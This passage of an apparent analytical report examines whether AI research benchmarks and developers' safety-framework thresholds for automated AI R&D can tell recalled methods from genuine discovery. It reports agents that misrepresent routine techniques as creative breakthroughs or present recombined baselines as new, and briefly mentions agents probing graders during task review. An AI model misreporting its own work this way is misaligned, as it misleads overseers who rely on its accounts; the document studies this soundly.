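These results are good evidence that GPT-4o wasn't winning medals by recognizing a competition's name and recalling what it had memorized. They tell us less about how much recall could inflate a score, because the agent won so few medals that there was little to inflate. If the reported margins are standard errors, the second check could also have missed a difference of about two percentage points, or roughly a quarter of the agent's medals. Both checks used GPT-4o rather than o1-preview, which won twice as many medals, and *MLE-bench* doesn't guarantee that the results hold for later models.

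Disguising a task also leaves the problem unchanged. An agent that doesn't recognize a competition on detecting cancer in tissue images can still see that it has to classify medical images, and use what it remembers about winning such contests. The check therefore detects reliance on recognizing the task, but not on known methods. This is nearly enough to support a speedup claim, since an agent that does equally well under a new name will probably do well on similar problems. It is weak support for a discovery claim, because an agent may recall the target method from the problem alone.

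### Why searches for copied text miss recalled methods

OpenAI also ran a plagiarism detector on every medal-winning submission. The detector looks for sequences of 23 tokens that the code shares with the top public solutions, ignoring variable and function names. No submission passed 60 percent similarity, the threshold for human review. The researchers acknowledge that reused high-level strategies are much harder to detect.

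Looking for copied text is a poor way to detect recall because long solutions are hard to memorize word for word. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on web text mixed with up to 3,162 copies of a mathematics test. The models hardly improved on the test with ten copies or fewer, but their scores jumped with around 100. That gain vanished when the researchers reworded the problems and kept the same numbers.

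The models also reproduced longer solutions less reliably, especially when they generated each token with some randomness, as chatbots usually do. With 316 copies in training, adding randomness lowered the largest model's accuracy by about 45 percent on solutions of up to 100 tokens, and by nearly 100 percent on solutions of 400 tokens.

Schaeffer and colleagues explain this with a formula for how poorly the model predicts each token of a memorized solution. If t is the token's position:

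prediction error at t = E + A ÷ t^α

Here E is the error that remains however far the model gets, and the second term shrinks as it gets further into the solution. The errors are negative logarithms of probabilities, so adding them up gives the chance of reproducing the whole solution. There are three cases:

- If E is above zero, the chance falls exponentially with length.
- If E is near zero and α is at most 1, the chance falls more slowly but still approaches zero.
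- If E is near zero and α is above 1, the chance levels off, and the model can recite long solutions reliably.

The last case occurred only with heavy repetition. In the first case, if E is 0.01 and we ignore the other term, the model has an 82 percent chance of reproducing 20 tokens, a 37 percent chance for 100, and less than a 2 percent chance for 400. For a training script of 3,000 tokens, the chance is about one in ten trillion.

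The idea behind a method is much shorter than the code that implements it. The core idea of SDPO, training a model toward what it would have written after seeing the feedback, takes about 20 tokens to state. An agent can remember that sentence, or just its meaning, and write all the code itself. A plagiarism detector would then find no match, even though the agent had recalled the target method.

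The largest model in these experiments had 344 million parameters, far fewer than current models, and the researchers used only one test. Larger models probably memorize long texts more easily, and the larger models in Spiesberger and colleagues' experiments did gain from training on reworded duplicates. But a model of any size needs to remember much less to reuse an idea than to copy the code.

In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) documented the same problem in research proposals. They gave 13 experts a total of 50 research documents written by AI systems and told them to assume plagiarism and look for the source. In 12 of the documents (24 percent), an expert found that the method matched earlier work step by step or took a large part of it without credit, and the earlier work's authors agreed. Including cases where those authors couldn't be reached raises the figure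 to 36 percent. The 12 included documents that earlier studies had showcased as examples of AI research.

The systems had their own plagiarism checks. The system that produced most of the documents used a language model to search an index of papers and compare each proposal with the ten most similar, which removed only about 1 percent of proposals. The experts may have been too quick to see copying, since they had instructions to look for it, and authors may be inclined to agree that someone took their idea. The same system also retrieves papers before proposing anything, so it may have looked up some methods rather than recalled them.

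### Supplying the method

Evaluators can also give the agent the method and measure how much its score improves. This takes more compute because every condition needs its own runs. In the speedrunning benchmark, Zhao and colleagues compared six conditions, from no hint to a combination of pseudocode, a description in words and a short paper. With four models, five ways of organizing the search and three repeats, they needed 6,840 runs, which averaged about ten hours each.

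The best model, o3-mini, achieved at most 20 percent of the human speedup without hints, about 40 percent with pseudocode, and 46 percent with all three hints. Many of the records were probably online before the models' cutoffs, so the models may have seen the solutions in training. But recall can't have added more than the agents' whole score without hints, which was under 20 percent.

The gain from the hints also shows how much recall could add to later models' scores. Having the method in a usable form added at least 0.26 (0.46 minus 0.20) to o3-mini's score. A newer model that has learned all 19 records in training might gain about as much without being any better at research.

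The size of the gain can mislead, however. A hint adds nothing if the agent already knows the method, and it also adds nothing if the agent can't use it. Evaluators therefore have to look at both scores:

| Score without the method | Score with the method | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | High | The agent didn't know the method but can use it |
| Low | Low | The agent can't make the method work, whether or not it knew it |
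| High | High | The agent knew the method, worked it out or found one as good |
| High | Low | The hint got in the way |

DeepSeek's R1 never scored highly, and it usually did worse with a single hint than with none, apparently because it tried complicated changes and introduced bugs. With all three hints together, it recovered up to 41 percent. An evaluator who had tried only one kind of hint would have badly misjudged how useful the method was to the model.

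The score also depends on the starting code. When Zhao and colleagues gave o3-mini all three hints but had it build on its own earlier code instead of a human record, it recovered about 60 percent of the first speedup, 20 percent of the second and none of the third. This version of the test is more realistic for a speedup claim, because researchers also build on their own code.

Giving agents the method is useful for testing a claim about speedup, because a forecaster needs to know whether agents can use what they know. For a claim about discovery, runs with hints only help explain failures, as the runs where agents were given the paper did in InnovationEval.

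### Reading the transcripts

A transcript can contain direct evidence of recall, such as GPT-6 Astra's search for "SDPO" in InnovationEval. Other signs are that the agent uses an exact setting on its first attempt, without any experiments that suggest it, or includes a detail that the task description omits. If the agent has web access, the transcript also shows which pages it opened. Wang, Bai and colleagues checked whether agents had looked up the original papers and found no cases.

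Reading the logs is slow because a single log in *FIRE-Bench* can run to thousands of lines of reasoning, code and output. The researchers had a language model propose explanations for why agents went wrong and cite the relevant lines, then checked every explanation themselves.

People need to review the cases that an automated checker flags. OpenAI had GPT-4o mini check the logs of all medal-winning submissions in *MLE-bench*. Among other problems, it flagged 14.1 percent of o1-preview's submissions as containing handwritten predictions instead of a model's output. People reviewed the flagged cases and found that all of them were false alarms.

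The absence of any sign of recall in a transcript is much weaker evidence against recall than the presence of one is for it. An agent can use a method without saying where it comes from, as people do with techniques they have known for years. Suppose evaluators think there is a 50 percent chance that an agent recalled the target method, and that recall leaves a visible trace 60 percent of the time. If they find no trace, the chance falls only to 29 percent (0.2 ÷ 0.7).

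Speedup claims and discovery claims both need this check. For a speedup claim, readers should check whether the agent found or remembered the answer to the task, but a remark about a well-known optimizer is harmless. For a discovery claim, readers should also look for the target method under any name.

### Judging whether the output is new

All these checks look for a known source. Evaluators can instead ask whether the agent's method is new, and many leave that judgement to a language model because experts are expensive. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models judge novelty and found that small changes in the set-up could reverse the verdict.

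*Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?*, a summary from Ai2, where several of the researchers work, describes a study that started with papers submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference. The novel group contained 154 highly rated papers whose originality most reviewers had praised and none had disputed. The less novel group contained 145 poorly rated papers with the opposite reviews. The researchers also asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 154 ideas, giving it only a research area, and assumed that these were less novel than the top papers. Six language models then judged the ideas, either one at a time or in pairs.

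One version of the prompt for pairs stated that conference reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not. Another version left out that sentence and only asked the judge which idea was novel. On pairs with an AI-generated idea, removing the sentence lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 52.6 points, to below 50 percent, with ties counted as errors. The model's verdict changed on 55.8 percent of the pairs.

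A judge that reverses its verdict on more than half the pairs is unreliable whether or not the researchers labelled the ideas correctly, because two opposite verdicts on the same pair can't both be right.

Testing the judge on human papers first doesn't solve the problem. On pairs of human ideas, the same change in the prompt lowered GPT-5.4's score by only about 7 points and Claude Opus 4.6's by about 21. An evaluator would have picked GPT-5.4 as the steadier judge, but it was the one whose score fell sharply on AI-generated ideas, which a discovery test has to judge.

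Giving the judge related papers improved accuracy by at most 16 points, and for some models it didn't help at all. In one case, a judge correctly called an idea novel, then read two papers that each contained half of it and dismissed it as a combination of existing ingredients. In another, a judge correctly recognized an idea as a mixture of known components, but changed its mind because the retrieved papers didn't contain that mixture. Judges can therefore err in either direction when deciding whether prior work contains the target method or only its ingredients.

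More expensive judges did no better. GPT-5.6 Sol with unlimited literature search cost ten times as much as Opus 4.6 with only five abstracts, and scored 11 points lower. Two systems built to judge novelty did worse than the cheapest ordinary prompt.

Other studies found that judges are too generous. In *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026), language models avoided calling ideas "not novel" and tended to find something new even when nothing was. Six models in *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) mostly gave scores in the middle of a five-point scale. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) found that judges consistently rated AI-written research questions as highly novel, while human experts disagreed. The studies differ on how high the scores were, perhaps because the first two used ideas written by people. For a discovery claim, generosity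 is the more dangerous error, because a generous judge will accept recalled methods as novel.

Agents make the same mistake about their own work. *Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave four agents 12 hours and eight H200 chips to improve the best published models on 20 scientific benchmarks. At least one agent succeeded on every benchmark, mostly with routine engineering such as tuning the learning rate or making the model larger. But in their reasoning, the agents regularly presented standard techniques as creative ideas. In run after run, Claude Code treated a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate along a smooth curve during training, as a creative breakthrough, although researchers have used such schedules for years.

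Zhong and colleagues call this novelty miscalibration. Because of it, evaluators can't rely on an agent's claim that its method is new, even if the agent isn't trying to deceive anyone. The miscalibration has little effect on a speedup claim, since the schedule improves the model whether or not the agent calls it new.

Experts seem to do much better, though the evidence is thin. Sternlicht and colleagues asked a computer science professor to judge 30 pairs without revealing which ideas came from AI. Opus 4.6 had got 25 of these pairs wrong, but the professor chose the human idea every time. The judging took about five hours, or ten minutes per pair, which is practical for the few results that people want to claim as discoveries.

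Even a perfect judge of novelty wouldn't measure recall directly, because an agent may have worked out an old method on its own. Evaluators therefore have to combine the judge's verdict with the dates and the transcript.

### Which checks each claim needs

A speedup claim needs a known mix of tasks and evidence that the agent hadn't seen the answers. A discovery claim also needs evidence that the agent hadn't already seen the target method. The table shows which checks address each requirement.

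| Check | For a speedup claim | For a discovery claim |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Compare scores before and after the cutoff to look for exposed answers | Keep only tasks from after the cutoff |
| Disguised task | Useful: detects reliance on recognizing the task | Little help |
| Search for copied text | Useful: detects copied answers | Not enough, because ideas leave no copied text |
| Supplying the method | Shows whether the agent can use known methods | Helps explain failures |
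| Transcripts | Look for the answer | Look for the answer and the target method |
| Expert search for sources | Rarely needed | Needed for every apparent success |

To measure the task mix, which none of these checks does, evaluators need the list they made before the run of test tasks with a usable published method, and a similar list for a sample of real work. Labelling the finished solutions helps to catch mistakes. Zhong and colleagues found hyperparameter tuning in 56 percent of the Claude Opus runs they analysed and changes to the model's architecture in 44 percent. But these labels describe only what the agent chose to do, and an agent may use a known trick on a task that also needed a new idea.

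The labels for a speedup claim can be rough. In the earlier example, the agent averaged 0.70 on tasks with a published method and 0.25 on tasks without one. Misjudging the share of real work that has a published method by ten percentage points changes the forecast by only 0.045. One exposed answer among 20 test tasks changes the average score by at most 0.05.

A discovery claim often rests on a single success, so one mistake can overturn it. If an agent matches the target method on only one of 20 tasks, and it read about that method in training, no evidence of discovery remains. Evaluators with a limited budget should therefore check the successes for recall first.

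## Checking what benchmark authors claim

Most people who quote a benchmark score can't compare dates, read transcripts or pay experts to search for sources. They can read the paper that introduced the benchmark, though, and that is often enough to see which claims the score could support. Three questions cover most of it:

1. What do the authors say a high score would show?
2. What knowledge do they withhold from the agent or forbid it to use?
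3. Do the two fit?

Authors usually state what their benchmark is meant to measure in the title, abstract or introduction. Their rules on prior knowledge can be harder to find, because they may be in the task instructions or an appendix, and some authors set no rule at all. The baseline also matters, since an agent gains nothing from remembering a method that the baseline already uses.

For the third question, it helps to imagine an agent that knows every published method and applies them well but never has an idea of its own. It would be very useful in a laboratory, so it should score well on a test used to support a speedup claim, but it should score badly on one used to support a discovery claim.

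### Blocking the answers and allowing the methods

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can rebuild the experiments in a machine learning paper. The agent gets one of 20 papers from the 2024 ICML conference and has to write all the code itself. The researchers worked with the papers' authors to divide the work into 8,316 small requirements, and the score is the weighted share that the agent meets. The best agent in their main test scored 21.0 percent. They also make a speedup claim, writing that agents able to replicate papers on their own "could accelerate machine learning progress".

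Agents may browse the web, but each paper has a blacklist that covers the authors' own code and any other replication online. Starace and colleagues say they want to measure whether agents can write and run complex experiments from scratch, since earlier work already tests whether agents can use existing research code. A program searched the agents' logs for blocked addresses, and people reviewed what it found. Of 646 runs, 10 had used a blocked source and so got a score of zero. The human participants had to follow the same blacklist but could use AI assistants.

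These rules suit the claim well. The imaginary agent with no ideas of its own could do very well on PaperBench, as it should, but it couldn't download the answers. A high score isn't evidence of discovery, because the agent is given the paper.

The blacklist doesn't stop a model from using code from its training data, though. Almost all the papers had code online, and Starace and colleagues warned that training on it might inflate scores. They thought the models of early 2025 were most likely unaffected because the papers were so recent, and they noted that the published code was often incomplete. The papers are now more than two years old, so anyone who quotes a PaperBench score for a current model should compare the model's knowledge cutoff with the date the code appeared.

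The same problem arises with a newer benchmark, FrontierCS 2. According to Faisal's *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (2026), researchers at UC Berkeley took 48 published computer science papers, deleted the code for each one's main contribution and asked agents to write something better. The agents had five hours and no internet access, and Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28. The agents couldn't look up the deleted methods, but they may still have remembered them. Whether the 28 successes are evidence of discovery depends largely on when the papers came out, which is why ResearchGym used only papers from after the model's cutoff.

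Starace and colleagues also suggest, in their impact statement, that a model with a high score would have some real ability to do open-ended research. PaperBench supports this broader claim less well, because it supplies the idea and open-ended research requires the agent to find one. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' shadow evaluations did nearly all the engineering themselves and still wrote papers that the graders rejected.

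### Making the best known method the baseline

A claim that a benchmark measures discovery needs a different defence, because evaluators can't blacklist what a model remembers. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is meant to test whether AI systems can "invent generalizable and scalable ML methods". Its 140 tasks range from optimizers to robot control. In each task, the agent may change one component of a machine learning system, and the evaluators test the new version in at least three settings.

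Lyu and colleagues took two precautions against agents "recalling public solutions" rather than inventing new ones. They turned off web search in the main experiments, and they gave every task the strongest established method they could reproduce as a baseline. They reason that an agent that merely retrieves a known method is unlikely to beat the best of them. Using these baselines is a good solution because the agent gets the code for all of them, so it hardly matters whether it already knew those methods.

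However, this only works for results that beat the best baseline. On each measure, the weakest human method scores 0 and the strongest scores 50. The strongest method on each task averages 42.6 overall rather than 50, mainly because different methods win on different measures. The best of the five agents, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 36.0. An agent that resubmitted the strongest baseline on every task would beat all five without inventing anything.

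An average below 42.6 therefore can't show how inventive an agent is. The relevant results are those above the human baseline. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 50.1 on optimization and theory, where the best human methods scored 41.3, and 45.6 on robotics, where they scored 41.7. Even these results need a check for novelty, because an agent may have combined two of the baselines or remembered a stronger method that Lyu and colleagues couldn't reproduce.

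Lyu and colleagues asked experts to assess submissions, and the experts found that agents mostly recombined ingredients from the baselines and presented the result as new. Novel components were rare, and the agents usually gave no reason why they should help. Lyu and colleagues also measured how closely each agent's code resembled each baseline. Agents whose code was more like the strong baselines tended to score higher, and the pattern was statistically significant for the three weakest models. The scores therefore partly reflect how well an agent imitates, but the paper includes enough evidence for readers to see that.

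### When a known method counts as algorithm design

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems improve the process that builds their successors. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li et al., 2026) argues that this depends on "whether an agent can design training algorithms", and it contains ten tasks designed to isolate that ability. Each task starts from the code of a research project. The agent has four hours to improve the project's algorithm, and the evaluators then run its code from scratch for up to 12 hours. A score of 0.1 matches the original algorithm's result, and 1.0 is the best value the measure can take. The average score over 290 attempts was 0.166.

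About 70 percent of the instructions are the same for every task. Chi and colleagues print one set in full, for a task where a language model learns to play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle game. The rules forbid outside "boards, demonstrations, trajectories, or weights", but no rule covers published methods. Agents may replace the project's algorithm, GRPO, with anything they like.

The original code solved 17 percent of the test puzzles. Five of the 29 configurations (combinations of a model and a reasoning setting) got a perfect score by switching from reinforcement learning to imitation learning. These agents generated puzzles, worked out the best moves and trained the puzzle-solving model to copy them. One agent also used DAgger, which lets the model being trained play and supplies the correct move for each position it reaches. Imitation learning and DAgger are both well over a decade old.

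The switch was a good decision and should count fully in a speedup forecast, but it isn't evidence that an agent can come up with a new algorithm. It also accounts for much of the best result. Claude Opus 5 at medium effort had the highest average of any configuration, 0.288, which would fall to 0.209 without the Sokoban task.

Chi and colleagues used a language model to classify 263 submissions by what the agents changed. It classified 122 as altering how the trained model learns, for example by changing the loss it minimizes. The other 141 only altered how the run goes, such as its length or learning rate. The first group averaged 0.226 and the second 0.126. This check can show whether an agent changed the algorithm, but not whether the change was new, so replacing GRPO with DAgger, an existing algorithm, counts the same as replacing it with an invention.

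Known methods can score well because the baseline is the project's own algorithm rather than the best published one. Chi and colleagues call their comparison the strictest available because both algorithms get the same hardware, time limit and evaluation, so only the code differs. But the comparison doesn't control for prior knowledge. In one task, the project takes a plain average of 72 image models. An agent tried several alternatives, including "greedy soup", a known technique that adds models to the average one at a time and keeps those that help. In the agent's own test, greedy soup reached 70.25 percent accuracy, compared with 68.8 percent for the plain average.

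The title and introduction of *AI4AI-Bench* suggest that it tests design, but its conclusion is more modest. Chi and colleagues write that today's agents "recover a competent default rather than design past one", and the scores support this. But if a future agent scored 0.8, the score would not support the claim that the agent had designed past a default, because it might have just used known methods better.

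The same mismatch is easier to see in RSI Bench, a set of 45 tasks from the company Scale AI. The tasks cover ten areas of AI development, from choosing training data to making finished models run faster. Yi and Gosai (2026) write in *Introducing RSI Bench* that it measures "new research ability, not the replication of known results". An agent's score is how much of the gap it closes between a working baseline and the best possible result. If the baseline solves 11 percent of problems and the agent solves 74 percent, the agent has closed 63 of the 89 points between the baseline and 100 percent, or 71 percent of the gap. The best of 13 models, GPT-6.2 Astra, closed 29.7 percent of the gap on average.

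Yi and Gosai support their claim by arguing that many problems in AI development have no known solution, and that where one exists it may not be the best, so the score measures how far an agent gets instead of comparing its answer with a key. This makes answer exposure less likely, but it doesn't distinguish known methods from new ones. An agent that closes 40 percent of the gap with a technique from a 2023 paper gets the same score as one that closes 40 percent with a technique it invented.

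Each agent receives rules along with its task, but the announcement doesn't specify whether they cover published methods or web search. It describes eight reviews that every task has to pass. Reviewers rerun the baseline, let agents try to break the grader and read the trial runs for rule-breaking, among other things. None of the reviews compares the baseline with the best published method. The final reviewers do check that a task is still hard for leading models, which provides some indirect protection because those models would probably have found a well-known method that nearly solved it.

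The missing rule also affects how people should interpret changes in scores over time. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra within about a month of each other, and they scored 24.9 and 29.7. Yi and Gosai take this as a sign that capability is moving quickly. If the newer model was also trained on more papers, that could account for part of the difference. That part would count as real progress for a claim about speedup, but anyone claiming new research ability would first have to subtract it.

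### Stating what the score includes

An author can avoid most of this confusion in a sentence or two. *AGENTGA* (Tan, Chin and Zhang, 2026) describes a system that launches a series of agents on the same problem and gives later agents the files of the best earlier ones. On 16 old Kaggle competitions, it placed above 71.1 percent of the human teams on average, compared with 57.6 percent for AIDE, an existing system running the same language model.

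Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have seen discussions, recipes or complete solution code for some of these competitions in training. They therefore ask readers to interpret the scores as the system's performance "given whatever public prior knowledge the underlying models bring", not as a measure of how well it solves each task from scratch. They didn't try to remove the contamination or build a new set of competitions, because they considered both outside the paper's scope.

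That position is sensible if Tan and colleagues only want to show that their approach is "a practical design choice", since people who enter competitions also read old solutions. But a complete solution to the same competition still exposes the answer, which inflates the score even for a practical claim. Using the same language model in both systems helps the comparison because both start with the same knowledge. Tan and colleagues concede, though, that the two systems may use that knowledge differently and that they haven't measured the effect. The difference could matter because AIDE used roughly a thousandth as many tokens as the other system, so it had far fewer chances to try remembered recipes. Rewriting the competition descriptions, as OpenAI did for MLE-bench, would have been a fairly easy way to test for part of the effect.

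The statement is also in an appendix, while the 71.1 percent is in the abstract. Many readers will see only the percentage.

News coverage makes the second question harder to answer. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports on a benchmark of 25 open problems in machine learning from the startup Synthetic Sciences. Agents get 12 hours, H100 chips and collections of research papers and datasets, and they have to work out how to measure their own progress. Claude Fable 5.2 did best, with an average score of 0.523. Access to papers suggests that agents may use known methods, which would suit a claim about doing research as people do it. But the article doesn't explain what the score means, how strong the baselines are or whether a solution has to be new. FrontierML is therefore not in the table below, which covers only benchmarks and tests described by their own authors.

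| Benchmark or test | The authors' claim | Rule on prior knowledge | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench (2025 design) | Agents that replicate papers "could accelerate machine learning progress" | Web allowed, but not the authors' code or other replications | Good, if the model hasn't trained on the code |
| MLS-Bench | Tests whether AI can "invent generalizable and scalable ML methods" | No web search; best reproducible methods supplied as baselines | Good for results above the best baseline, weak below it |
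| AI4AI-Bench | Tests "whether an agent can design training algorithms" | Outside data and weights forbidden in the printed instructions; no rule on published methods | Poor for new algorithms, good for improving a given project |
| RSI Bench | Measures "new research ability, not the replication of known results" | None in the announcement | Poor for new methods, good for improving a given baseline |
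| AGENTGA on Kaggle | "A practical design choice" | Public knowledge allowed, with an explicit statement | Good, though known solutions may inflate scores |

The AI4AI-Bench and RSI Bench papers discuss design, self-improvement or new research, but on both benchmarks any known method that beats the baseline raises the score. This mismatch is probably common, though five cases are too few to estimate how common. Lyu and colleagues' comparison of MLS-Bench with 19 other benchmarks offers a hint. They record whether each benchmark calls for a new method, tests it in several settings, takes account of scale and limits what the agent can edit, and they mark only three of the 19 as fully requiring a new method. Their comparison has no column for what the agent may already know, although they clearly care about the problem.

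Readers can also mistake a description of the tasks for evidence about the agents. *MLRC-Bench* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) focuses on research competitions that "demand novel methodologies" and scores the results with objective measures. A reader might assume that any agent with a good score found a novel method. To support that, authors would have to show that known methods score badly on the same tasks. The simplest way is to run several known methods and publish the results, as MLS-Bench more or less does with its baselines.

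This mismatch undermines high scores much more than low ones. Recall usually raises a score, so when an agent is free to use everything it has read and still does badly, contamination can't explain the result. The objection therefore doesn't affect the main finding of Yi and Gosai, that recursive self-improvement "isn't here yet". That finding has another weakness, which is that the best possible score isn't always achievable, so 29.7 percent doesn't show how close agents are to what a good researcher would do. The rule on prior knowledge will matter more as scores rise and people start citing them as proof that AI can do new research.

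### Rules that are stricter than the claim

The reverse mismatch would be a benchmark that claims to measure practical usefulness but bans knowledge that any researcher would use. None of the five is a clear case, but PaperBench comes closest. Researchers who want to build on a paper normally start from the authors' code if there is any, so PaperBench's ban on that code makes it understate how quickly an agent could get a published method running in practice. The ban is still reasonable, because the code is so close to the answer and because the ban matches the situation of a researcher working from a paper that came without code.

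MLS-Bench's rule against web search would be a problem if someone used its scores to forecast faster research, because researchers who build AI do search the web. Its subtitle refers to "building better AI", which a reader could easily take as a practical claim. Lyu and colleagues tested how much the rule affects scores by giving agents a search tool. The gains were generally modest, and agents could match them by continuing to refine their work. The researchers conclude that agents lack the ability to turn knowledge into testable ideas more than they lack knowledge.

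Asking models to invent something may lower their scores more than denying them web access. In another experiment, Lyu and colleagues replaced the instruction to innovate with one that invited ordinary engineering, such as tuning settings and applying known techniques. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about the same, but the other models improved, especially after several rounds. For those models, the main scores are too low to use in a speedup forecast. An evaluator who wants to support both claims could run both versions and report the scores separately.

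### A statement authors could print

Authors can fix many mismatches without running anything again, by printing a few lines beside the main score. For AI4AI-Bench, the lines might read:

The claim is that a score above 0.1 means the agent's code produced a better model than the project's own algorithm did under the same conditions. The agent may use anything it learned in training, including published training methods. It may not draw on the final evaluation or, in the Sokoban task, on outside puzzles, demonstrations, recorded games or trained weights. A language model sorted the submissions by which parts of the training procedure they changed, but it did not judge whether a method was new. The evidence does not support claims that the agent invented an algorithm, that it would improve on the best published method, or that it does better or worse than a human researcher.

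## Checking what AI developers' safety frameworks claim

AI developers also use tests of research ability to decide how carefully to handle a new model. A developer's safety framework sets the rules for these decisions through capability thresholds. Each threshold describes an ability a model might gain and the precautions the company will take once a model has it. Benchmark authors who overstate what a score means mislead their readers, but a developer that makes the same mistake may leave a dangerous model without enough protection or delay a harmless one.

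Anthropic and OpenAI both have thresholds for AI research, because a model that speeds it up could bring on other dangers before anyone is ready for them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for each area of risk, High and Critical. If a model reaches High in AI self-improvement, OpenAI has to meet a stricter security standard. If it reaches Critical, OpenAI has to halt further development until it has specified strong enough safeguards.

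OpenAI has already rated a model Critical, though for cybersecurity rather than self-improvement. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, the company then encrypted saved copies of the model, monitored all its work with tools and added alignment tests that can block a model from internal use. It also paused any internal work that broke the new rules.

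Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) does not require a halt at its AI research threshold. Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for threats, to fund ambitious security research, and to publish reports on the risks of its models, with some outside review. It also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but doesn't commit to following them if other developers don't.

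The wording of thresholds changes between versions, so anyone quoting one should check which version it comes from. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and the thresholds below come from version 3.4, which took effect on July 8. OpenAI's thresholds come from version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, dated April 2025. When OpenAI published a separate document on legal requirements in May 2026, it described the framework as still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

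### Anthropic's threshold: replacing the staff or doubling progress

Anthropic's threshold is for "automated R&D in key domains", which include energy, robotics and weapons as well as AI. For now the company evaluates only AI research, partly because it is easier to assess. A model can cross the threshold in either of two ways.

One criterion is replacement, which would require Anthropic to conclude that its models could fully substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers for no more than five times the cost. If a researcher costs $1 million a year, a model that does the same work for $5 million still qualifies.

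The other is acceleration, which would require Anthropic to observe or expect AI capabilities improving at twice the normal rate. The normal rate is either the rate it would expect without much help from AI or the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models, whichever is faster. It must also be plausible that automated research, rather than extra staff or chips, accounts for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

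The acceleration condition is about how fast research progresses, so methods that agents recall count towards it. If agents doubled the rate of progress only by applying methods from old papers that nobody had had time to try, the danger would be the same as if they had invented everything. But the condition also requires that the trend seem likely to continue. Each recalled method helps only once, so a burst of them might double the rate for a few months and then run out. To judge whether an acceleration will last, evaluators have to ask how many useful published methods the laboratory has yet to adopt.

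To replace an entire research staff, an AI would also have to invent new methods, as some researchers do, although Anthropic doesn't mention this requirement. An agent that applied every published method well but never had an idea of its own might take over most of the staff's hours, but it couldn't replace all of them. A test suited to a speedup claim would not reveal that the agent couldn't invent new methods.

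### Why doubling productivity doesn't double progress

In Anthropic's example of a doubled rate of progress, developers in a normal year use 3 times as much computing power and their algorithms become 3 times as efficient. Together these have the same effect as 3 × 3 = 9 times the computing power, which Anthropic calls a 9× effective scaleup. Doubling the rate would fit two normal years of progress into one, for an effective scaleup of 9 × 9 = 81×.

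It would be easy to expect 18 instead. But progress of this kind compounds, so the way to compare rates is to ask how many normal years would produce the same result:

rate of progress = log(effective scaleup in a year) ÷ log(9)

An 18× scaleup equals only 1.32 normal years of progress. AI that automates research mostly improves algorithms and doesn't by itself build more chips. If computing power keeps growing 3× a year, algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27 (81 ÷ 3), which is three normal years of algorithmic progress.

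| Algorithmic progress in one year | Gain from algorithms | Gain from computing power | Effective scaleup | Overall rate of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3× | 3× | 9× | 1 |
| Twice the normal rate | 9× | 3× | 27× | 1.5 |
| Three times the normal rate | 27× | 3× | 81× | 2 |

So AI would have to triple the rate of algorithmic progress to double the rate overall. (The factor would be smaller if algorithms contributed more than half of normal progress.)

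Anthropic points out that doubling researchers' productivity isn't the same as doubling progress, because doubling the inputs to research doesn't necessarily double the results. Likely reasons are that experiments need chips as well as people, researchers duplicate one another's work, and the easiest improvements tend to come first.

Nobody knows how algorithmic progress depends on researchers' productivity, but suppose for illustration that it rises with the square root. Doubling productivity would then speed up algorithmic progress by a factor of 1.41. Computing power would still grow at its normal rate, so the overall rate would be (1 + 1.41) ÷ 2 = 1.21 times normal. To reach Anthropic's threshold, researchers would have to become nine times as productive.

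Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy described AI compressing two years of progress into one. Anthropic (2026) corrected this wording in April 2026, explaining in its changelog that readers could have taken it to mean doubling researchers' productivity, when it meant doubling overall progress in AI capabilities. Under the square-root assumption, the first reading sets the bar at a factor of two and the second at a factor of nine.

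A high score on an AI research evaluation therefore falls far short of this threshold, even if every recalled method counts. In an earlier example, agents made 60 percent of a laboratory's work five times faster, which made the work as a whole 1.92 times as fast. If that figure describes researchers' productivity, progress would be about 19 percent faster rather than twice as fast.

### OpenAI's thresholds: an assistant, a scientist and a faster generation

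A model reaches OpenAI's High level for self-improvement when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what those researchers had in 2024. Engineers mostly implement, debug and tune existing methods, so this is a speedup claim, and recalling such methods should count toward the level, except for methods the researchers were already using in 2024.

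OpenAI's High level is probably much lower than Anthropic's threshold. If an assistant's work is worth as much as the researcher's own, productivity doubles, which would raise the rate of progress by 21 percent in the example above. A model could easily reach High and remain far below Anthropic's threshold, and the two companies' ratings would not contradict each other.

The Critical level stands for fully automated AI research, and OpenAI gives two signs of it. The lagging indicator is a model producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeping this up for several months. OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from o1 to o3, which would take four weeks at that pace. This is another speedup claim, and because the speedup must last, a short burst of gains from recalled tricks again wouldn't qualify.

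The framework's leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent", a phrase it doesn't define. People who accept all the same results could therefore disagree about whether the indicator has nearly been met, because they mean different things by "scientist". Someone who thinks a scientist's job is to run good experiments could argue that it has, since Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert in TasteVal. But someone who expects a scientist to find new things would point to the shadow evaluations, where the graders rejected both of the agents' main papers.

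The table gives the claim that each wording implies. Neither company's definitions mention recalled or published methods, so the last column is an interpretation.

| Threshold | Claim it implies | Should recalled methods count? |
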